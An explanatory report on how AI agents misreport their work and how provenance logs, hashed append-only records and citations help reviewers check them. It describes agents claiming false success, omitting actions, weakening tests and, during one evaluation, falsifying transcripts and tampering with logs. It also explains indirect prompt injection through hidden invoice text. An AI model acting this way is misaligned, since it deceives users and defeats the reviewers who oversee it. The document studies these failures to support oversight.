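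The agents had usually done real work before overstating it. One ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin's startup, using a stand-in for the real service, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. A reviewer who checked only that the tests had passed would have missed this mistake.

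Correcting such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages.

The challenged claims came from the data behind *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment in that study. The study includes only problems that developers corrected in conversation with the agent, so it omits mistakes they fixed without comment or never noticed.

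### What the reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also draws on SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and measures how much of an agent's work appears in its final message. On average, these reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

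The 9.4% figure makes the omissions look more serious than they are. The method links each claim to at most one action, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report made four claims. Even a flawless report with four claims could account for only about 7% of a session that long. Many of the missing actions also wouldn't interest a reviewer, who seldom needs to know about every file the agent opened. The study doesn't separate these from omissions that could change a decision.

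Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference in omitted actions was about 1.6 percentage points, so an incomplete report is little help in spotting a session that went wrong.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it rated 35.3% of the claims unsupported. They drew no conclusion from this figure because the model had failed their validation test. It agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 claims, and in 37 of the 44 disagreements it accepted a claim that the human rejected. The true share of unsupported claims could therefore be higher.

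The researchers also tested whether reports drift toward the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the plan and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. A positive result means the report looks more like the plan than the log. The difference rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions.

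Part of that correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be positive. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that agents report what they meant to do instead of what they did.

### Pull requests whose descriptions don't fit the code

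A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project, and its description is often the first thing a reviewer reads. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They gave each request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type.

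Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. File type measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. Task type measures whether the description's wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61, a threshold they chose using 600 requests that two of them had labeled by hand.

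By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. But the score detects rough signs of a mismatch and doesn't show whether a particular sentence is true. In the labeled sample, 74% of the requests it flagged were misaligned, and it missed 45% of the misaligned requests. An alternative method that compared the meaning of the text and the code numerically flagged 60% of all requests, but only 8% of its flags in the labeled sample were correct.

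The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned requests by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22% understated what had changed, and 18.8% had incomplete or placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent requests and 80% of the others. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent requests, and projects accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues report that high inconsistency was still associated with lower acceptance after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the amount of code.

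Even so, the descriptions may not have caused the rejections. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty change sets and markers of unfinished work, which suggests that some of these requests contained little or no code. A project would reject such a request even if the agent described it accurately.

The inconsistent requests that projects accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the others. A few very slow cases greatly raise that 55.8-hour average. The study's breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 accepted requests, implies an average of about 34 hours.

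### Complaints from users

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for failures that users had noticed. Their software extracted 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned an agent that misreported its own actions. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

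These are shares of complaints, and people tend to post about failures that are unusual or annoying. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many respondents had experienced it.

The survey also suggests that complaints may undercount false reports because users may not notice them. Respondents expected the failures they considered most severe to be the hardest to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both severe and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the exact ratings are uncertain.

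### Putting the rates on a common base

Four of the studies allow a rate for all runs or reports, including those in which nothing went wrong.

| Study | What counts as a false report | Share of problem cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Claim of success after a failed task | 36% of failed runs | 6% of 9,876 runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | Skipped files that the report denies or doesn't mention | 80% of incomplete reviews | 55% of 1,140 runs |
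| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | Not applicable | 37% of 435 reports |
| Gong and colleagues | Low similarity between description and code | Not applicable | 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from how often the agents fell short. They failed 18% of the customer-service tasks but left 68% of the file reviews incomplete. A reviewer who wants to apply either row's rate to her own agent therefore needs to know how often that agent fails to finish its work.

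The other two rows differ mainly in how strict a standard each study used. Yang and colleagues counted a report as faulty if it contained a single bad claim, even when the work was otherwise fine. Gong and colleagues looked for a large overall mismatch, which one false sentence in a long description might not produce.

### Why an agent's report may be wrong

One explanation is that agents infer a result and then report it as something they observed. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, but its log ended with commands that only displayed the state of the files. The agent may have treated the last step as done. Advani similarly found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview tended to argue in its reasoning text that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

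Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training might encourage agents to overstate what they did. Graders who can't see the work may, like human raters, prefer a convincing report to one that admits a gap. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does what it reports, so it never learns the difference between finishing a task and saying it has finished. Showing graders the log would help in the first case. In the second, the agent would also need harder tasks that it sometimes fails.

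Some direct evidence supports the first account. OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, one of its 2025 models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports after 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the remedy didn't carry over to long file reviews or other parts of the training counteracted it.

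A third possibility is that the agent is deliberately deceiving the user, but a mismatch between its report and the log can't establish that. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Their experiment rules out some innocent explanations, because the files were available and the agent's own record showed which ones it had opened. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent used that record when it wrote the report. An agent's admission after a user challenges it is also weak evidence of deception, because the agent may have discovered the error only when it looked again.

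Evidence of deception has to come from more than a mismatch between an agent's report and the record, such as attempts to hide what happened. When Anthropic monitored its Mythos 5.1 model, it found no long-term strategic deception, but it did find that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

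In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organization, which found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tested ways to tamper with those logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A reviewer who compared those agents' reports with their transcripts could have found no discrepancy, because the agents had falsified the transcripts too.

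## Recording where each result came from

To compare an agent's report with its source data, a reviewer needs a record of which data the agent read and what it did with them. In the invoice case, the clerk has to know whether the agent opened the order and, if so, which version. She also has to know who wrote the record, because OpenAI's agents have falsified their own transcripts.

### The W3C provenance model

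*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a general model for describing where things came from. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or a program. In the invoice case, the AI agent, the supplier and the purchasing department are all agents in this sense.

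Named relations connect the three types, and each points from a result back to something earlier. If the AI agent read both documents and compared their totals, the graph for its first claim includes these links.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| The claim "invoice matches the order" | was generated by | The comparison |
| The comparison | used | The totals from the invoice and the order |
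| The order total | was derived from | Version 2 of the order |
| Version 2 of the order | was attributed to | The purchasing department |
| The comparison | was associated with | The AI agent |
| The AI agent | acted on behalf of | The company |

If the agent never opened the order, the clerk can see that no path connects the claim to the order. If it opened last year's order, the path leads to the wrong document.

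W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each version of a document as a separate entity, so if purchasing corrects the order an hour later, the graph still links to the version the agent read. In the primer's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the record from the chart to a set of regional totals, then to the government data behind them, and identifies the man who produced both the chart and the totals.

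A path does not prove that the source shaped the result. PROV-DM gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting process used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an agent can open an order and then write its sentence without using the order's total. PROV has a relation for recording a derivation but doesn't specify how to establish that one took place.

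### What the record should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record for each action. Four describe the work: the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran, what came back or changed, and the sources the agent drew on, each with a hash (a digital fingerprint of its contents). The other four are the software versions, the automatic rules that checked the action, any human approval, and any other agent that requested the action.

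The record should hold the raw result of each tool call, because the agent may have misread it. For example, an agent might write "delivery confirmed" after reading a carrier's notice that confirms only dispatch. A clerk checking the log could catch the error if it contained the notice, but not if it contained only the agent's note. Even a raw result can be incomplete, since an agent may filter a code checker's output down to one line before the log can store the rest. Logging the exact command would reveal the filter.

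The time matters too, because it shows which version of the order was current, or whether a health check ran before or after a new version of a service went live.

Transformations are harder to capture. If an agent adds up invoices with a script, the log can record the script and its inputs. But if the language model writes the total directly, the reviewer has no calculation to inspect and has to redo the sum. The eight fields describe actions, so a reviewer who starts from a sentence in the summary also needs a link from that sentence to the actions behind it.

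Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This omission probably matters little for checking facts. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning text is something the model wrote, not an observation of how it reached its output, so a model may cite a passage it never used.

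Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao proposes fixing four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim.

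### Who writes the record

Wang and colleagues distinguish links by their origin. The software that runs the agent can record a link as the agent works, a person or model can infer one afterward, or the agent can declare one about its own work. Declared links are the weakest because, like the summary, they are only the agent's own report.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, through a permission that names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that carries the mail each keep records. For one email, all three records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, along with a hash it had computed from the attachment itself.

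For one email to a press address, the agent's log shows that a named user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that every email to a press address met the policy. A reviewer who read only the agent's log could easily have mistaken the confirmation for approval. Another email went out during an hour for which the server's log was lost, so nobody can tell whether it met the policy. Zhao calls that result "undecidable" and asks the auditor to name the missing record.

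The clerk could use the same approach. The company's document system can record whether the agent opened the order, and its mail server can record whether the agent wrote to the warehouse. Neither record depends on what the agent reports. But if the agent can edit other software's logs, those logs are little more trustworthy than the agent's own.

### What hashes and append-only logs can prove

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's exact contents. Changing one digit of the order changes the hash. If the record contains the hash of the order the agent read, the clerk can confirm that the file on her screen is identical. She can't reconstruct the order from the hash, though, so the company must also keep the file.

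An append-only log accepts new entries but is meant never to change old ones. To make changes detectable, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

previous-hash field of entry *i* = H(entry *i* − 1),

where H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. To hide the change, the forger must rewrite entry 41 and everything after it. Somebody who controls the whole log can do exactly that, unless an outsider already holds a later hash to compare. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about companies that run their own append-only logs: outsiders still have to trust the company.

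The Flight Recorder therefore publishes hashes on a public blockchain. It first combines the entries of each batch into a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes together until only one, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company reveals one hash per level of the tree. A tree over 80 million entries has about 27 levels, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs just 3 KB of proof for a log that size. These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps, and public logs of website certificates use Merkle trees.

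In tests on simulated agent work, the Flight Recorder detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. These results are expected from the mathematics of hashing, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype works. The overhead measurements are more informative. Recording an action took about 48 extra microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions cost $2.30.

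None of this shows that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. It also can't guarantee that new entries are genuine once an attacker controls the computer that writes them. *Mandato* (2026) claims that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. Unless every action has to pass through the recorder, a chain of hashes alone can establish only that nobody removed an entry.

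An auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write to find actions that never entered the log. If the bank's statement lists 41 payments and the agent's log lists 40, one payment is missing from the log, even if the log's hashes are intact. Zhao recommends checking each record against the other, which would also reveal a payment that the agent logged but never made.

### Influence and support

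Wang and colleagues group methods by how they represent an agent's work. Structured logs list events, such as requests, tool calls and outputs, in order. Execution graphs add links that show which steps depended on which. Evidence graphs connect claims to the material that supports or contradicts them. Some systems also use provenance while the agent is running, for instance to block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted web page. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C model to workflows that include AI agents.

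The survey's most useful distinction is between influence and support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause the agent to make a payment, but the note doesn't justify the payment. An order in the company's files may support the agent's claim even if the agent never read the order. A log shows which documents the agent used. Someone still has to read a document to judge whether it supports a claim, and usually has to rerun the agent under changed conditions to find out whether the document influenced the agent.

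For example, a tester could run the payment agent several times, with order totals of $9,000, $10,400 and $12,400. If it writes "invoice matches the order" every time, the order total didn't influence that sentence. Recording every word the agent processed wouldn't reveal this. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to log each step rather than every word, and to use the resources they save to replay runs and to have people judge whether the sources support the agent's statements.

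They found few systems that combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as verification and recovery from errors. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their catalog tests the whole chain from source to result. They also found no reported protection against tampering in the logging systems they compared. They built their sample by following citations from 15 starting papers and did not use an independent second coder, so they may have missed or misjudged some work. Systems such as the Flight Recorder suggest that logging systems are beginning to add tamper protection.

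### Arranging the record around claims

Kim and colleagues' system, LEDGER, picks out the log entries that bear on a claim so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. It runs alongside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, copies the session transcript unchanged, and converts its rows into "trace records." These steps follow fixed rules and involve no interpretation. LEDGER marks missing or unfamiliar rows instead of dropping them.

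A second AI agent then groups the records. It combines a command and its output into one evidence node, and related nodes into a phase such as inspecting, executing or validating. Files, tables and plots get their own nodes. The same agent adds six types of link: a requirement *frames* a step, a step *uses* or *produces* a file, a finding *informs* a later step, a result is *checked by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim. The reviewer selects a claim, follows the links back to a file or command, and opens the original record.

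Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies. In one, Codex analyzed hourly air-quality measurements and reported each pollutant's daily pattern. The graph connected the reported pattern to a plot and tables, then to the script that produced them. It also showed the script's failed first run, caused by a missing software component, and the repairs that followed.

In the other, Codex added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. The agent checked how the function should handle missing points in the network only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run. With the graph, a reviewer could see which test covered which behavior.

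These examples show that the software can produce a usable path from claim to evidence. They don't show that reviewers find more errors with it, since the researchers ran no user study and did not measure how many links were correct. This matters most for the *supports* links, which are themselves claims by an AI agent. A wrong link could send the reviewer to harmless evidence and away from the relevant file. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and keep the original records one click away for that reason. (A later section covers how well reviewers use such records.)

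### Correct answers with an improper basis

Provenance can reveal a problem even when the result is right. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) ran a language model three times on each of five invented company decisions. The model had to choose an action and cite the records that governed it. The files also contained drafts, expired waivers and research notes, which the model was told to reject.

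The model chose the expected action in all 15 runs, so a check of the actions alone would have found no errors, but in six runs it cited records that had no authority over the decision. All six came from two cases in which no record had that authority. One was a harmless change to an internal design theme, and the other was an unresolved proposal to use biometric data, for which the model cited a research note.

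The source an agent relies on matters even when its result is correct, because using the wrong source can later lead to a wrong action. An agent that approves a correct payment based on last year's order will approve the wrong amount if it does the same after the price changes.

Salas also tested a system with a separate step for deciding which records apply. One version made no improper citations, and another made two. The system used 40% to 73% more model calls than the simple approach, not counting a planning step that both shared, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. The test had five cases, all written by the system's designer, so the results show that an agent can take the right action on improper grounds, but not how often this happens.

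In a separate test, the model reported that it had completed a data-processing agreement with a supplier, but it did not have the evidence the task required. Although it had reviewed its own plan, it accepted this report and closed the job in all three runs. Software that required specified evidence for each task did not close the job.

The usefulness of such software depends on its rules. When Salas applied a rule for spotting incomplete files to 30 new sets of documents, the rule flagged all of them, including seven that reviewers had judged complete, so the flag didn't help identify the 23 they had judged incomplete.

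### Lost links, storage and privacy

Longer chains are more likely to break. If the software preserves each link with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, a chain of ten links has only about a 60% chance of surviving intact. Delegation adds links, because a main agent may receive a subagent's conclusion without the files behind it. The main agent's log then accurately records that a message arrived, but doesn't connect it to those files. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by storing the identity of the agent that requested the work and the hash of the matching entry in that agent's log, which helps only if both logs survive.

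Agents often summarize their history when it grows too long for the model to process at once, and these summaries can also leave out the information needed to trace a result to its source. In a stress test, Salas had a model revise its work after two corrections, using either a summary of a long history or records retrieved from a log. In each of three conditions, the model recovered the correct state in all 40 runs with the records. With the summaries, it did so in one, seven and none of the 40 runs.

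The comparison favored the records, which were about 5,600 tokens (short units of text) long, while the summaries had only 400 or 800. In a later test, summaries preserved what the model needed in all three runs. So condensing a history doesn't always destroy the links, but someone who has only the summary can't tell whether it has.

Keeping everything takes storage space and can expose private data. The Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per action take up much less space than the documents themselves, which may contain bank details or medical records. The system can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so that an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can read only those three. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read all of it.

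*Mandato* stores hashes in place of some sensitive values, which a company can disclose later if necessary. The log therefore retains less personal data, but a reviewer can check less until someone gives her the values. Hashing alone is weak protection for something like an invoice total, because a computer can quickly try every plausible amount. Designers can prevent this by combining the amount with a secret random value before hashing it.

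### Accurate records of false sources

Provenance shows where a claim came from but doesn't establish that the claim is true. If a fraudster sends the company a forged invoice with his own account number, a perfect record will lead the clerk to the forgery, and the hash will confirm that the agent read that file. To detect the fraud, she has to compare the invoice with something the fraudster didn't supply, such as the account number from earlier payments.

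A source can also manipulate the agent through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. For example, a supplier might use white text on an invoice to tell the agent to report that the totals match. An ordinary log would show that the agent opened the invoice and then recommended payment, but not that the hidden text caused the recommendation. Some systems reviewed by Wang and colleagues mark outside material as untrusted and track where it goes, so that it can't determine a payment or a recipient without being noticed.

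*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and people check on the diamond through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, people can't tell from the footage that it is gone. The system may have information about the tampering, but if people train it by comparing its answers with what they see, they will reward it for saying that the diamond is there. The center wanted to find a way to train a system to report the information it has instead of what a person watching would believe.

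In that case, opening the source data doesn't help, because the footage is the source data. Additional cameras help only if whoever falsified what one camera shows can't do the same to the rest. A more ordinary case is a coding agent that can edit the tests that check its work. The log accurately records that every test passed, even if the agent weakened the tests beforehand. Provenance does help here, because it can show who produced the evidence. The clerk has much more reason to believe that the goods arrived if the receipt came from the warehouse's own system than if it leads back to a file the agent created.

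## Citations and whether they support the claims

A provenance record can run to thousands of entries, and most readers of an agent's summary see only its citations. What a citation proves depends on how the system produced it, which readers can't tell by looking at the citation.

### Five ways to attach a source

Many AI search products add citations as they write. The software finds documents, gives each one an ID and passes them to the model, which puts IDs beside its sentences. *CITECHOICE* (2026) includes example instructions that imitate those of products such as ChatGPT Search. The model must use only the pages it receives, cite a source for every factual sentence, and state what is missing instead of guessing. If the software rejects IDs it didn't assign, a citation proves that the model received the document, but not that the document supports the sentence.

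A system can also write first and search for support afterward. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes two versions of this. In one, the model answers from memory and a search then looks for matching passages. In the other, the model reads some documents before answering, but a separate search still chooses the citations. Either way, a citation can show at most that a supporting passage exists, not where the claim came from.

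In a third method, described in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin et al., 2024), a model selects passages from the sources before writing anything. It then groups them into planned sentences and writes each sentence from its group. The citation shows which passages the model was working from. The model can still misstate them, but the reader has to check each sentence against only a few lines.

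A fourth method is for the agent to quote its sources verbatim. Software can then confirm the wording, as in the debate experiments, but not that the passage means what the agent claims. Without this check, models sometimes misquote their sources. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, journalists rated news answers from four AI assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In one, Perplexity quoted a statement that the EU's membership criteria "remain unmet" by Turkey, but the source's wording was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation."

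The fifth method measures influence by removing parts of the input. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the input into parts, such as sentences, and deletes random combinations of them. After each deletion, it measures how probable the model's original response still is. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

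where p is the probability of the original response, and vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ estimates how much part i contributed. If the order total has a weight near zero for "invoice matches the order", the agent probably didn't use it.

Deleting combinations of source passages helps when two passages contain the same fact, because removing only one of them might not change the summary. As few as 32 deletions gave useful estimates of each passage's influence. However, the method needs the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also measures only how much a passage influenced the summary, not whether the passage supports the summary's claims.

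### The test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin and colleagues, provides a standard test of whether a source supports a statement. A statement *s*, made at time *t*, is attributable to a set of sources *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is understood as of time *t*. The system must also identify *P*, so the test's full name is "attributable to identified sources".

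Putting "according to" and the source's name in front of a claim often makes it easy to see when the source doesn't support the claim. For example, if a carrier's notice mentions only that goods were dispatched, "According to the carrier's notice, the warehouse received the goods" is plainly wrong. Reviewers can make this check without deciding whether the source is true.

A source may no longer support a claim if it is out of date. In late May 2025, journalists in the EBU and BBC study received answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. An article from 2024 would support the claim that Francis was pope in 2024, but not that he was still pope when the assistants answered.

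### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, scored whole answers with two measures:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need support

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations.

Suppose the payment agent writes a four-sentence report, with one claim in each sentence.

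| Sentence | Cited documents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "The order total is $10,400." | Order | Full |
| "The invoice exceeds the order by $2,000." | Invoice, order | Full, but only from the two together |
| "The warehouse received the goods on March 3." | Carrier's notice | None, because the notice confirms only dispatch |
| "The supplier offers a discount for early payment." | None | None cited, though the invoice mentions the discount |

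The citations fully support two of the four claims, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the four citations help to support their claims, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. That figure counts both citations in the second sentence, although neither document is enough by itself. If each citation had to support the whole claim alone, only the order cited in the first sentence would count, and precision would fall to 25%. Published precision figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers treated partial support the same way.

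An agent can improve one measure at the expense of the other. If it attached all three documents to every sentence, recall would rise to 75%, because the invoice supports the discount. But only four of the 12 citations would help, so precision would fall to 33%, and the clerk would have to open three files for each sentence. If the agent instead dropped the citation to the carrier's notice, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the clerk would know no more about the delivery.

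Citations to trivial words can distort the scores too. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer cites documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which the user already knew, but none for "three months." The average over all citations would look good even though the one fact the user asked for has no source.

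Neither measure counts omissions. If the agent deleted its last two sentences, both scores would be 100%, but the report would no longer mention delivery.

### Correct citations the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model had the document in its input and the document causally affected the statement. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory, then cites a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The researchers call this post-rationalization.

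An agent that guesses and then looks for support will search for documents that agree with its guess. This can mislead a clerk even if she only cares whether the order supports the claim, and not how the agent reached it. Suppose purchasing issued an order for $12,400 and later replaced it with one for $10,400, but the invoice is for $12,400. The agent guesses that the invoice matches the order, searches for an order totaling $12,400 and finds the old version. The clerk follows the link and sees two matching totals, with nothing on her screen to suggest that a newer order exists.

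Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took short phrases that the model had cited in its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the questions again. Such a phrase alone doesn't support a claim, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered document.

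The researchers pasted the original phrase into another document and had the model answer again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The model seems to have matched words within documents that were already on topic.

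The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which overstates the result. The 57% is the rate at which one 2024 model cited a document altered to trap it, and the experiment didn't measure how often its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The model may have taken its answer from the right document and then added the altered one because the words matched. The experiment is therefore better evidence of careless citation than of answering from memory. A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited document and check whether the answer changes, which the researchers list as another condition of faithfulness.

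### Training models to cite

Developers first trained models to cite so that people could rate the answers without having to research each question themselves. OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues, 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and had to collect quotations as it browsed. People compared pairs of answers along with their references, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train the model. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. But the researchers warned that a capable model could pick the sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

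DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, 2022) backed each answer with a quotation, and the software forced the quoted words to match the source exactly. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The answers met both standards for 80% of a set of factual questions from Google users and 67% of a set of questions from Reddit that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to 90% and 80%.

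Raters in both projects saw the evidence and were told to consider it. More recent preference data often comes from people who simply choose the better of two answers, and they may reward citations that don't support the text. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed such choices with a statistical model in which a positive coefficient means a feature makes an answer more likely to win. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. An AI model trained on these choices would gain almost as much from adding an irrelevant citation as from finding one that supports its claim.

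Researchers seem to be more careful than users of the general search platform. *SciArena* (2025), which collected preferences about answers to scientific questions, found that its users clearly favored relevant, correctly attributed citations and were less swayed by the length of an answer.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of those scientific comparisons, made by 102 researchers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as entropy:

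diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources have a diversity of 2, while four citations to the same source have a diversity of 0.

When one answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in citation count lowered that chance by 3.5 points. These effects are small and may not apply to people outside research, but they show that people don't always prefer answers with more citations.

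Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. Hou and colleagues gave four models the same answers, without the sources, and asked them to choose between the answers, considering accuracy and "appropriate use of citations". The models favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation. One model, Skywork, was also 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra citations.

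None of these judges could tell whether a citation supported its claim, because they didn't have the source text. Training a model with one of them could therefore change how the model's citations look without making them more accurate. Some developers do give the judge the source text, and the next section covers software that does this.

### Audits of AI assistants in 2025

Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of four AI search engines provides a baseline. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

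Journalists in the EBU and BBC study found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the AI answers they rated, and a significant problem of any kind in 45%. They rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025 to the same 30 news questions, asked in 14 languages.

Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News but cited five other sources.

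The study's design may have encouraged this. Each question began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's own material where possible, and the researchers suggest that Gemini may have said it was doing so without having found any. The journalists were also judging how AI companies had treated their own employers' work, so they had a stake in the results, though they probably knew that work well.

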